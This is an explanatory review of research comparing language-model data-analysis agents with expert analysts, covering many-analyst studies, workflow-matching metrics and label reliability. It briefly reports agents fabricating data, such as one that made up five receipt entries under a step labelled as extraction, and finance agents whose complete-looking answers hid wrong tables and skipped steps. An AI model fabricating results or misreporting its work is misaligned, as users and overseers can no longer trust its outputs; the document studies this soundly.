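# How language models' data-analysis workflows differ from expert-written ones

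## What is a data-analysis workflow, and how do experts' workflows vary?

Data analysis turns recorded observations into an answer to a question, such as whether a market has become more efficient or whether a hospital's new schedule has shortened waiting times. A data-analysis workflow is the series of steps, each with its own smaller goal, that leads from the data to the answer. Until recently, people carried out all of these steps themselves and left only the arithmetic to software. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text and computer code, can now pick the variables, clean the data, run the statistics and write the conclusion when given a dataset and a question.

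Experts' workflows differ from one another, often by a lot, so any comparison between a language model's workflow and an expert's has to start from that variation.

### One question, from raw data to verdict

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. A red card ejects the player from the match, and whether a foul deserves one is often a judgment call. They obtained records on 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and on the 3,147 referees those players had played under in their careers. Each of the data set's 146,028 rows lists how many matches one player and one referee shared and how many red cards the referee gave the player.

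Before analyzing the data, an analyst has to frame the question, which mostly means deciding what could be learned from the data. These data record who received cards but not how the players behaved, so an analyst could use them to find whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, but not why.

The analyst also needs an estimand, the exact quantity the analysis is meant to estimate. "More red cards" could mean several things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that referees send off light-skinned players in 4 of every 1,000 encounters and dark-skinned players in 5. The risk difference is then 1 in 1,000. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a red card in one group by the odds in the other, is (5/995) ÷ (4/996), or about 1.25. Both numbers are correct, but the risk difference sounds negligible and the odds ratio sounds considerably larger. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran,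 Fogliato and Wu, 2026), which gave the same soccer data to language models, fixed the estimand in advance because two analysts who report different quantities can appear to disagree when they don't.

The next step is exploratory data analysis, which means examining distributions, missing values and oddities before choosing a statistical model. Here it quickly reveals problems. Only 1,586 of the players had a photograph from which anyone could judge skin tone, and the players without one tended to be newcomers to these leagues. Dropping them is easy, but it leaves a sample of more established players. The club and league columns can also mislead, because they give each player's club when the organizers collected the data, while the red cards may date from years earlier, at a different club in a different country.

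The analyst also has to represent skin tone as a number. Two raters scored each photograph on a five-point scale. They mostly agreed, but one put 626 players in the lightest category and the other put 451. The analyst can average the two ratings, use one of them, or collapse the scale into "light" and "dark". This choice is a fork, which *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) defines as a discrete analytical choice with two or more defensible options.

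The analyst faces more forks when fitting a statistical model, an equation that relates red cards to skin tone. The analyst can treat the outcome as a yes or no, which suggests logistic regression, or as a count, which suggests Poisson regression. Each player and each referee appears in many rows, so the rows are not independent pieces of evidence, and statisticians have several accepted ways of allowing for that. The analyst also chooses covariates, the other variables that the equation holds fixed while it estimates the effect of skin tone. Position could be one, since defenders might collect more red cards than forwards. A specification is one complete set of choices through all the forks, and it gives one estimate. The teams that analyzed the soccer data used 14 optional covariates between them. Those alone allow 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, combinations, though not all of them would be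 defensible.

A check is a step that tests the data, a method's assumptions or the output, but does not itself produce the result. One team analyzing the soccer data found that five outliers strongly influenced its estimate. Other teams then looked for the same problem in their own work and did not find it. A robustness check re-estimates the result under another defensible specification to see whether it holds. When one team leader suspected that the club and league covariates explained why some teams had found nothing, the organizers asked the ten teams that had used those covariates to rerun their statistical models without them. A multiverse analysis extends this to every defensible specification and reports all the results.

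The last step is the verdict, where the analyst states whether the data support the hypothesis. This step is separate from estimation because two people can disagree about whether an odds ratio of 1.2 with a wide margin of error counts as support.

### How an agent goes through the same stages

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Bertran and colleagues gave each of their agents a Python session that kept its variables between steps, a command line and a file editor, and stopped the work after 250 messages or an hour. With the soccer data, an agent might begin with a few lines of code that load the file and print the column names. It reads the output and writes the next piece of code in response, perhaps to count the missing photographs. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error message and writes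 a corrected version. In later turns it builds the skin-tone variable, fits a regression and prints an estimate, and it finishes by writing a report. The loop doesn't guarantee that every stage happens, so a check takes place only if the agent writes code for it.

A run is one complete, independent attempt at a task. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions or code versions. People also leave trajectories if software logs their work.

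### Many experts, one dataset

The soccer project was a many-analyst study, in which independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. It involved 61 analysts in 29 teams, and 38 of the analysts held a doctorate. The teams first worked separately, then commented on each other's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their work before submitting a final analysis.

The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. Their odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference between the groups. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect. This dispersion, the spread of results across analysts working on the same data, was smaller than the extremes suggest. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and the 2.93 had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66,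 so it provides almost no information. Significance depended on the precision of an estimate as well as its size. One team's 1.03 was significant because its interval was very narrow, while another team's 1.28 was not.

Silberzahn and colleagues tested whether weaker analysts caused the spread and found little support for the idea. The nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials had a somewhat higher median odds ratio (1.39, against 1.30 for the rest), but their results varied about as much. Teams whose methods their peers rated highly arrived at much the same odds ratios as teams with lower ratings.

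Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, looked for the source of such variation on a larger scale. They gave 73 teams immigration figures and survey data from 31 countries on what people think governments should provide, and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Everyone who finished became a coauthor regardless of the result, which removed the usual reward for a striking finding. Seventy-one teams reported numerical results, from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams also reached different verdicts, with some giving a separate one for each of two measures of immigration. Of the 89 verdicts, 54 were against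 the hypothesis, 23 were in favor, and 12 were that the data could not test it.

The organizers then coded 166 distinct decisions behind the statistical models, including characteristics of the teams, and found no two models alike. The decisions common enough to analyze, together with the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, left 95.2% of the variance in the estimates unexplained. However, much of the variance can go unexplained even when the decisions are known. When the organizers simulated 2,304 specifications on a computer, 23 known decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. Interactions between decisions are a likely reason. A covariate may matter only with a certain sample or estimator, and a list of single decisions misses that. Researchers also interpreted similar numbers differently, since the share of a team's tests that statistically supported its verdict accounted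 for only about a third of the variation in verdicts.

Some of the spread seems to have arisen because the teams had different estimands, meaning they set out to estimate different quantities. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose between measures of immigration and among six outcomes, including health care, pensions and housing, and there is no reason why immigration should affect attitudes to all of these equally. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that the study imitated a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. Engzell's explanation doesn't help someone who reads a single team's paper and never learns that another estimand was available.

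The largest of these projects put the disagreement on the same scale as ordinary statistical error. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, had 164 teams of finance researchers test six hypotheses about yearly trends in a futures market, using 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018. A standard error measures how much an estimate would move if chance had delivered a different sample. Menkveld and colleagues wrote each team's estimate as

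$$X_j = e_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is this familiar sampling error and $e_j$ is the value toward which team $j$'s own choices lead, however much data it has. They called the resulting spread across teams the nonstandard error, and measured it as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates.

For the hypothesis about market efficiency, the median estimate was a decline of 1.1% a year, and the nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points. Sampling error of the size the typical team reported would produce a spread of about 3.4 points. One team reported growth of 74,491% a year.

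Some of the dispersion came from choices that are easy to identify. Market efficiency here means how closely prices resemble a random walk, and a team could test that by comparing price movements over seconds with movements over minutes, or days with months. Teams that used short intervals tended to find that efficiency fell, while some that used long intervals found that it rose. Averaging also contributed to the dispersion. A quantity that halves one day and doubles the next ends where it started, but its average daily change is +25% (the average of −50% and +100%), so a team that builds a yearly trend by averaging daily changes can get it badly wrong. Hypotheses that left teams fewer choices, such as the one about the trend in clients' share of trading volume, produced less dispersion.

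The quality of the teams' work made more difference here than in the soccer study. The nonstandard error was 25% smaller for each standard deviation increase in how well a team's code reproduced its results, and 33% smaller for each standard deviation increase in peer rating. Rounds of feedback, which included seeing the five best-rated papers, cut it by 47% overall. The teams' credentials and experience did not reduce it.

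All three projects chose questions that can be analyzed in many ways, so they may show expert disagreement near its worst. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) is a better guide to typical disagreement. It covers one claim from each of 100 published studies, drawn by stratified random sampling. At least five analysts reanalyzed the original data for each claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. The estimates agreed less well. Only 34% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size, and 57% were within 0.2. Experiments held up better than observational studies. The analysts knew the original conclusions, which may have pulled some of them toward agreement, so fully independent analyses could vary more.

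### Watching analysts at work

Many-analyst studies mostly compare what the teams submit. In *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging*, Zhao, Gal and Krishnan (2024) recorded the process of analysis, using software that saves every piece of code a person runs in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its output. They collected 97 trajectories, 93 from computer science students and only 4 from professionals.

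In the first exercise, 32 students explored records of traffic crashes in Chicago. They all had the same instructions, but their cleaning code ranged from 3 to 51 lines and covered 1 to 12 columns. Students often repaired fewer errors than they said they had, which is a good reason to log code instead of asking people what they did. Those who filled in missing values were more likely than those who deleted them to name the city's west side as a crash hotspot. Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that differences in conclusions were statistically significant, but they say in the body of the paper that this link was not.

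The later exercises asked for a statistical model that predicts flight delays, and they allowed a comparison between students and professionals. The professionals wrote less code, ran it fewer times, and used a larger share of it to display the data. They more often set their models' parameters by hand, where students kept the defaults, and their workflows were simpler and more linear. With only four professionals, these differences are suggestive at best. The professionals also had a slightly shorter task, because they did not have to apply their model to a second year of flights.

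Zhao and colleagues conclude that people vary more in how they set up a problem, through exploring and cleaning the data, than in how they model it. The flight data only partly support this, because most participants handled missing values the same way, by deleting the rows. This was a poor choice because the values were missing due to flight cancellations, which only one of the four professionals noticed. Even trained analysts can agree simply because they all took the same shortcut.

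An examiner who graded agents using one soccer team's code as the answer key would have marked down most of the other 28 teams, including some whose methods their peers admired. A fairer reference is the range of specifications that competent people choose, however an agent's distance from it is measured. The range still needs limits, and an agent should get no credit for matching the 74,491% trend or the coding mistakes that the organizers of the immigration study found when they reran the teams' code, even though professional researchers produced both.

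## How can a model's workflow be compared with an expert's?

Most tests of data-analysis agents grade the final answer, but a correct answer can come from work that an expert would reject. In a corporate finance example from *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026), an agent had to compare first-quarter revenue with the same quarter a year earlier. Its revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the reference answer, but it took them from a different table than the task prescribed, and the two tables may not agree in the next quarter. Across 30 finance runs, every answer looked complete and plausible, but according to the logs, 15 runs had used the wrong table and 27 had skipped an expected part of the analysis.

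*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of data agents, points out that repeated success does not prove that an agent's strategy is reliable, and that a failure does not show which earlier decision caused it. Open questions, such as the one about red cards, also have no agreed answer to grade against.

Researchers have therefore developed ways to compare the workflows themselves. The four described below differ mainly in whether they compare steps, decisions, edits, or choices that experts have approved.

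### Matching the steps

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded freelancers and four agents doing the same 16 office tasks, four of which were data analysis. Software logged every mouse and keyboard action the freelancers took, with a screenshot of each. These recordings were far too detailed to compare directly with the agents' recordings. They averaged 5,831 actions, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls, while the agents' averaged about 34.

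Workflow induction turns both kinds of recording into a short list of steps. A program first cuts the recording wherever consecutive screenshots differ sharply, measured by the average squared difference between their pixels. This produces too many cuts because zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels. A language model (Claude Sonnet 3.7) therefore merges neighboring pieces that belong together. The same model then writes a sub-goal for each piece, such as formatting a spreadsheet, and groups the pieces into larger and larger steps until one step covers the whole task.

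To compare two workflows, the model pairs up the steps that correspond, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand. They then calculate two percentages:

$$\text{match} = \frac{\text{matched steps in both workflows}}{\text{all steps in both workflows}} \qquad \text{order} = \frac{\text{matched steps kept in order}}{\text{all matched steps}}$$

Suppose an analyst opens the files, cleans the data, plots the distributions, fits a regression and writes a report. An agent loads and cleans the data in one step, fits a regression, draws a chart of the result and writes a report. The analyst's first two steps match the agent's first step, the two regressions match, and so do the two reports. Seven of the nine steps across the two workflows are matched, so the match is 78%, and the order score is 100%. Both scores are high even though the agent never examined its data before choosing a statistical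 model.

The match also depends on how large the steps are. Wang and colleagues found that agents and people shared most of their top-level steps, but one level down, agents matched only 34.9% of people's steps even when those people also wrote programs.

A match also doesn't mean that the agent did the step properly, because the sub-goals used to label steps often just repeat the user's instruction. In one case, the label described a script for extracting data from five receipts, but the agent had made up the five entries. A step that really extracted the data could have had the same label.

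### Counting shared decisions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared finished specifications instead of steps. They gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, the question about immigration and social policy that 73 research teams had already analyzed. They then described each specification by 174 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether it uses logistic regression or whether its sample includes Italy. The similarity of two specifications is their Jaccard index:

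$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of decisions with a "yes" for each specification. The index divides the number of decisions that both use by the number that at least one of them uses. Here are two invented specifications with five decisions each:

| Fork | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Support for government job creation | Support for government job creation |
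| Immigration measure | Immigrants' share of the population | Immigrants' share of the population |
| Survey year | 2006 | 2006 |
| Statistical model | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
| Covariate | Unemployment rate | National income |

The two specifications share three decisions and use seven distinct ones in total, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. It is below one half, even though they agree at three of the five forks, because each disagreement adds two decisions to the denominator. The index excludes decisions that neither specification uses. If it counted those as agreements, the two would agree on 170 of the 174 decisions, or 98%, and most of those agreements would be on decisions that neither used.

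The index gives every decision equal weight, which is a weakness. Each country has its own entry, so two specifications that use the same 13 countries but differ at five other forks would score 13/23, or 0.57. The pair in the table scores lower, even though it differs at only two forks. Alizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that yes-or-no coding may miss tacit judgment. An index of 1 is not a realistic target, since the median similarity between two human specifications was only about 0.45.

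Another problem is that they coded the human teams' and the agents' decisions differently. For the human teams they used the file that the original project's organizers had compiled, but for the agents they searched the code and output for particular text patterns. If the search misses a decision because an agent wrote it in an unexpected way, the agent will look less like the human teams than it is. This may account for part of their finding that the two agents resemble each other more than either resembles the humans.

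### Comparing mixes of edits

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies projects in which someone rewrites the same code dozens of times, which neither of the previous methods was designed for. The projects come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. Many competitors publish their notebooks with a history of saved versions, and the researchers collected 4,465 of these histories from 134 competitions. In seven of the competitions, they could compare 430 human histories with the work of two agents: Codex, which keeps revising a single solution, and MLEvolve, which develops several at once.

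Every change from one version to the next receives labels for the kind of edit, its purpose, its size and its effect on the score. There are ten broad kinds of edit, including data work, training, validation and ensembling, which means combining the predictions of several models. Counting the labels gives each group a mix, for example 10% data work and 6% ensembling. The distance between two mixes $P$ and $Q$ is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

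$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of edits of kind $i$, and $m_i$ is their average. The result is 0 bits for identical mixes and 1 bit for mixes that share no kind of edit. If a person divides their edits equally between data and modeling, while an agent makes 10% of its edits to data and 90% to modeling, the divergence is about 0.15 bits.

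With the ten broad labels, Codex was about as close to the top human competitors as the human groups were to each other. A finer list of 85 labels clearly separated Codex from the top competitors. For example, adding a new model to an ensemble and adjusting the weights of the existing ones both count as ensembling on the broad list, though they are quite different steps.

The divergence also depends on which runs are included. In one comparison, Codex was farther from the human mix than MLEvolve was (0.077 bits against 0.054). In another, which used a group of MLEvolve's best work, MLEvolve was 0.09 to 0.12 bits from every human group, and Codex was closer. Adding more Codex runs reduced its divergence from 0.077 to 0.041. With so few runs (Codex had 11 at first), ranking the agents against each other means little.

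A mix also doesn't show order, so Yan and colleagues separately counted how often people and agents changed direction or went back to an approach they had abandoned.

The human trajectories are incomplete, too. Competitors can experiment on their own computers and publish only some of what they tried. Only 45% of the human versions have a score, compared with about 99% of the agents' versions. The main differences remained when Yan and colleagues used only the scored human versions, but that check can't account for work that competitors never uploaded. Some of the published work is also not the competitor's own. In 21% of the 430 trajectories, at least one version was nearly identical to code in someone else's notebook.

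### Scoring against experts' decisions

An agent can differ from every human analyst and still make sound choices, so resemblance is not the same as quality. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring quality by counting how many of a model's choices experts would defend. *K-Bench* (2026) contrasts this approach with other data-analysis benchmarks, which grade short answers or finished products.

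Gu and colleagues gave 11 analysts 12 datasets and research questions, including the soccer data. The analysts worked independently and recorded their decisions. They then judged whether each other's decisions and GPT-4's additional suggestions were justified, and met to settle disagreements. They agreed much less often about GPT-4's suggestions than about their own decisions, and many of the suggestions were left out of the answer key. The key has 536 decisions: 118 about which variables matter, 246 about how to transform the data and 172 about statistical models. The soccer question alone has 77 acceptable transformations and 41 modeling decisions.

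A model taking the test submits a list of variables, code that transforms the data and code that fits a statistical model. A transformation counts as correct if it produces the same column of values as one in the key, and can also count if it applies the same operations to the same columns with a slightly different cutoff. For variables and statistical models, GPT-4o checks whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

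If $R_i$ is the set of decisions in run $i$ and $G$ is the answer key, then

$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{|R_i \cap G|}{|R_i|} \qquad \text{coverage@}k = \frac{|(R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_k) \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2pc}{p+c}$$

where $p$ is the average precision and $c$ is the coverage from $k$ runs. Gu and colleagues used ten runs. For statistical models, where each run submits only one, they capped the denominator of coverage at $k$.

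Suppose the key has ten transformations, and an agent submits the same four in every run, three of them correct. Its precision is 0.75, its coverage is 0.3 and its $F_1$ is 0.43. Another agent with the same precision, whose runs vary enough to find six of the ten, has an $F_1$ of 0.67. Rewarding this variety makes sense if the user wants to see the range of defensible analyses, but precision matters more if they plan to run the agent only once.

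The best $F_1$ in 2024 was 44.8 out of 100, from an agent that used GPT-4o. Coverage of the statistical models was below 13% for every language model tested. These systems are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

The method has two gaps that remain when it is used to test newer models. It counts a sound choice as a mistake if none of the analysts thought of it. Gu and colleagues also don't score exploration or interpretation, so an agent might not lose points for ignoring the missing photographs in the soccer data or drawing the wrong conclusion from its estimate. *SciWorkBench* (2026) has a wider scope, including whether the data are reliable and what conclusions the evidence can support.

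### Can the labels be trusted?

Language models do much of the labeling in these studies and sometimes also grade the labels. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge whether the sub-goals it had written fit the recorded actions. It approved 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps, but its instructions were to approve any actions that attempted to make progress toward the goal. When the researchers checked these judgments by hand, Cohen's kappa was 0.637, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

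Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini label a sample of versions, then trained two smaller models on those labels to label the full set of 151,088. GPT-5.4 mini also ran both agents in the study. In a human audit of 100 edits, 81% of the purpose labels matched human judgment. But the divergence depends on the labels for the kind of edit, and when two different models assigned these, their labels had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.64.

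The automated matching in *BLADE* did better. Two of the researchers reviewed 615 outputs and judged between 92% and 97% of them correct, depending on the task. But the errors can accumulate. GPT-4o scores a statistical model by first describing the code in words (97% correct) and then comparing the description with the key (92%). If the errors are independent, both stages are correct about 89% of the time.

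Other benchmarks give mixed evidence on how closely models' grades match experts'. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a model's grades for agents' individual turns agreed closely with those of three human experts (kappa = 0.851 on a sample of 50 turns). In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three models' ratings of whole analysis reports agreed only moderately with experts' ratings and differed from one another, so the researchers relied on the experts' ratings. The *ClawTrack* grader had a detailed rubric for each task and scored only one turn at a time, which is probably easier.

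Labeling errors distort the comparison most when they are more common for one group than for the other. Suppose people and agents both check their data in half of their analyses, but the labeling model misses 10% of the people's checks and 30% of the agents'. The measured rates would be 45% and 35%, a ten-point difference that doesn't exist. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that labeling errors can exaggerate or reverse a relationship. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that different models also make different errors, so the result may depend on which model does the labeling.

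One precaution is to audit the labels for each group separately. Yan and colleagues did this for their purpose labels and found 80% agreement on human edits, 85% on Codex's and 75% on MLEvolve's. This is somewhat reassuring, but with 40 edits or fewer in each group, the audit could easily miss a difference of ten points. A more direct test is to run the same comparison with human labels and with model labels, and see whether any differences between groups disappear or change sign. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) applies this test to text data.

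### Who are the humans?

The people in these studies are not all experts. Wang and colleagues hired 48 freelancers through Upwork, three for each task, and screened them by their past work and client ratings. They did not control for expertise and noticed that it varied. The freelancers' average success rate on the data-analysis tasks was 82.3%. About a quarter of all the human workflows involved AI tools. The tasks, such as checking attendance records and comparing spending with a budget, are closer to office work than to research.

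Alizadeh and colleagues have the most credible expert comparison group, with 20 research teams drawn at random from the original 73. However, the conditions differed, because the agents could search the web and the original project had published its results years earlier.

Eleven analysts wrote the answer key for *BLADE*. Seven were graduate students and four worked in finance or technology. They averaged six years of experience in data analysis, but not necessarily in the subjects they were analyzing, which included how chimpanzees learn to crack nuts. The answer key is therefore better evidence of sound statistical practice than of how a specialist in the subject would analyze the data.

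The Kaggle competitors range from Grandmasters, the site's highest rank, with 423 trajectories, to Contributors, the lowest named rank in the collection, with 1,932. Yan and colleagues can partly correct for this range in skill by comparing agents with the people who finished near the top of each competition. Studies of open research questions have no leaderboard to identify the best analysts. Credentials are a poor substitute, since the best-qualified teams in the soccer project disagreed about as much as the others did.

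## Do models take the same steps in the same order as people?

Models mostly take the same steps in the same order as people, at least in broad outline. The most direct evidence comes from a study in which Wang and colleagues gave 16 office tasks to freelancers and to four agent setups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source coding agent OpenHands, run separately with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each setup attempted every task, producing 64 agent trajectories to compare with the 48 human ones. Four of the tasks were data analysis, such as building a predictive model and turning stock data into slides, and the other twelve tested engineering, computation, writing and design. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable, so some of the failures described here are probably rarer now.

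Human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. The agreement on order is limited evidence that agents work like people, because most of these tasks allow only one sensible order. For example, an analyst has to open a file before cleaning it and calculate results before presenting them.

The 83.0% match is an average over the five skills. The match was 84.5% for data analysis and lowest for design, at 72.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' workflows diverge more from people's as tasks become more open-ended. Research questions may therefore produce less agreement than these tasks, since asking whether referees are biased is far more open-ended than checking attendance records.

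The average also seems to reflect the cases where agents did best. Across all pairs of a person and an agent, the match was 74.6%. It rose to 84.4% when the agent finished the task and the person worked without AI tools. The paper doesn't explain why its headline figure is so much closer to the second number. Two people doing the same task matched on 83.5% of their steps, so an agent that finishes matches a person about as closely as another person does. Agents matched one another less closely (70.2%), largely because some got stuck partway.

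In the study, people who handed a whole task to an AI tool had the least typical workflows. They matched people working unaided on only 40.3% of steps, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging instead of building. People who used AI for a single step matched on 76.8%. An agent's workflow can therefore look more or less human depending on how the comparison group used AI.

All of these comparisons start from a written task. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman and Bhuiyan, 2025), a survey of 45 agent systems, divides a data science project into six stages and finds that most systems concentrate on exploration, visualization and modeling. Most neglect the earlier stage of working out what the organization needs to know and getting the data, and the later stage of putting a model into use and monitoring it. An experienced analyst might begin by telling a client that the question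 is the wrong one, and a study that gives everyone the same instructions is unlikely to capture that.

### The same step, done differently

The match was much lower for the smaller steps within the steps that matched. It averaged 34.9% when the person had also written programs and 7.1% when the person had not. OpenHands with GPT-4o raised the 34.9% average considerably, matching 60.0%, while the other three setups matched between 20.0% and 30.0%.

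Much of the difference comes from the tools. Agents used programs 93.8% of the time, even for visual work such as designing a logo. They made the stock slides mainly with Python and the command line, while people switched between Excel or a Jupyter notebook for the data and PowerPoint or an AI slide maker for the presentation. In the data-analysis runs without programs, an OpenHands agent got stuck looking for its files and never reached the analysis.

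People and agents can do the same analysis with different tools. A person who averages a column in Excel clicks on a cell, types a formula and reads the result, while an agent writes a script and runs it. Hardly any of the small steps match, but the average is the same. The 7.1% figure therefore probably makes the analyses look more different than they were.

The tool does affect what the worker sees. In a spreadsheet, the data change on the screen after every edit, so people notice many mistakes without looking for them. People who write programs see only what the program displays and have to inspect the rest deliberately. Wang and colleagues found that proficient people often made such checks, especially when they worked through programs, for example by opening a file to see whether it contained a valid image or by going back over a calculation. After creating a file, most agents also checked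 that it existed or looked at its contents, but they lacked the continuous view that a spreadsheet provides.

People also went back to the instructions while they worked, particularly on long tasks, and agents generally did not. People may reread because they forget details. Agents have less need to, because their instructions normally stay in the text that the model processes at each turn. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may also reread to clarify what the next step requires before they make a wrong assumption. Agents made calculation errors in 37.5% of the data-analysis cases, probably because of false assumptions about the instructions. For example, one agent grouped records by date although the task did not call for it. Rereading might have prevented some of these errors, but the study did not test this.

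### Do agents fail because they lack a plan?

If agents fail because they take the wrong steps, giving them an expert's workflow should help. Wang and colleagues tried this on two tasks that agents had failed. In one, the agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, and it made up the numbers on its first attempt. Given a person's workflow as an example, it looked at the bills one by one, extracted the figures, combined them and completed the task correctly.

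The other was a data-analysis task on which Manus could not find the files it needed. Showing it the human workflow did not help, probably because Manus already had the right steps but could not carry out the first one. When a person collected the files, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. These are single demonstrations, so they can't show how often an example would help, but they suggest that it helps most when the agent has no obvious way to solve the task with a program.

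Weaker models may have trouble with the plan itself. In *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 354 wrong responses in a study of mostly small open-source models. Only a small fraction of the errors came from faulty code, and most came from higher-level reasoning, such as forming the wrong hypothesis or stopping too early. GPT-4o-mini sorted the errors into these categories, so the exact proportions are uncertain. An outline of the steps would show that an agent stopped early but not that it had the wrong hypothesis, because an agent testing the wrong hypothesis and an expert testing the right one can both list "test the hypothesis" as a step.

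### Similar plans, different maps

*GeoAnalystBench* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has a clear example of how much an outline can leave out. The benchmark contains 50 mapping and spatial-analysis tasks, mainly from tutorials. Specialists wrote a plan and working code for each. One task is to find hot spots for car crashes along the roads of Brevard County, Florida, using crash locations from 2010 to 2015. The table shows the expert's plan for this task beside one from ChatGPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with corresponding steps in the same row.

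| Expert's plan | ChatGPT-4o-mini's plan |
|---|---|
| Load the data | – |
| Define crash hot spots by time | Select peak-time crashes |
| Copy the crashes to a new layer | Copy the selected crashes |
| Snap the crash points to roads | Snap the crashes to the road network |
| Join the crashes with the road layer | Join the crashes with the roads |
| Add fields for the crash count, then calculate the crash rate (two steps) | Calculate the crash rate per road segment |
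| Run a hot spot analysis (Getis-Ord Gi*) | Run a hot spot analysis |
| – | Draw the hot spot map |

Snapping moves each crash point onto a nearby road, and joining links each crash to the record for that road. The Getis-Ord Gi* statistic identifies places where high values cluster more than chance would explain. Under Wang and colleagues' scoring method, 13 of the 15 steps (87%) match between the two plans, and all 13 are in the same order.

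The maps were still very different. The expert's map showed crash rates along stretches of road, while the model's code analyzed crash points and marked areas where crashes clustered, so the two analyses in effect estimated different things. A transportation department that wants to know which roads are dangerous needs the expert's version, because the model's map highlights general areas instead of particular roads.

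The model's plan included a crash rate for each road segment, but its code did not follow that plan. Zhang and colleagues prompted for plans and code separately, so nothing required the code to follow the plan. They interpret the result as showing that experts think about how crashes relate to roads, while language models look for general statistical patterns. One task and one small model are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

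In another case, the expert and ChatGPT-4o-mini differed in a smaller detail. Both mapped the range of elk in southwestern Alberta from GPS positions using the same three methods: an outline around all the positions, a density map and a clustering algorithm. But the model's code divided the density map into cells twice the optimal size, which made the map coarse. Neither plan specified a cell size, so comparing the plans would not have revealed the problem.

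### When agents inspect, estimate and report

Plans also leave out timing, which agents' logs can include. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) provides the most detailed record. It uses data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighboring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. Pennsylvania did not raise its minimum wage. The analysis is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in employment at the Pennsylvania restaurants from the change at the New Jersey ones.

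The agent was GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 model. Gunsilius and colleagues were building a statistical correction for agents that pick their analysis after seeing the results. They ran the agent once on all the restaurants and then 3,000 more times, each time on a random sample of 150. They told it to explore several defensible analyses and to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. Other agents labeled the purpose of every step in 2,944 of the 3,000 replays, and the researchers divided each replay into ten equal parts.

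In the first tenth of each run, 85% of the steps inspected the data, such as by reading the codebook, counting missing values or calculating summary statistics. The few agents that inspected nothing there were still setting up their software. Estimation appeared in every later tenth and was most common near the middle. Agents also started writing their reports around the middle, and 23.5% of them edited the analysis script after starting the report. Verification here means testing or rerunning the script and checking the output, so most of it has to come after the script exists.

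A textbook would recommend looking at the data before fitting a model. However, 97.9% of the agents also ran an analysis before writing any script, so they had seen some results before they wrote the code for their final analysis. A researcher with a preregistered plan would have fixed the final analysis before seeing any results. The agents' order is partly due to the instructions, which invited them to explore and asked for reusable code only for the final analysis. Human researchers also often look at results before settling on a specification. Gunsilius and colleagues did not record people doing the same task, so the logs can't show whether agents do this more often than people.

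The labels are limited because GPT-6-Luna both carried out and labeled the steps, and it gave each step only one purpose. The logs contain only summaries of the model's reasoning, so the model probably compared results before choosing among them more often than the logs show.

### How much does a shared outline prove?

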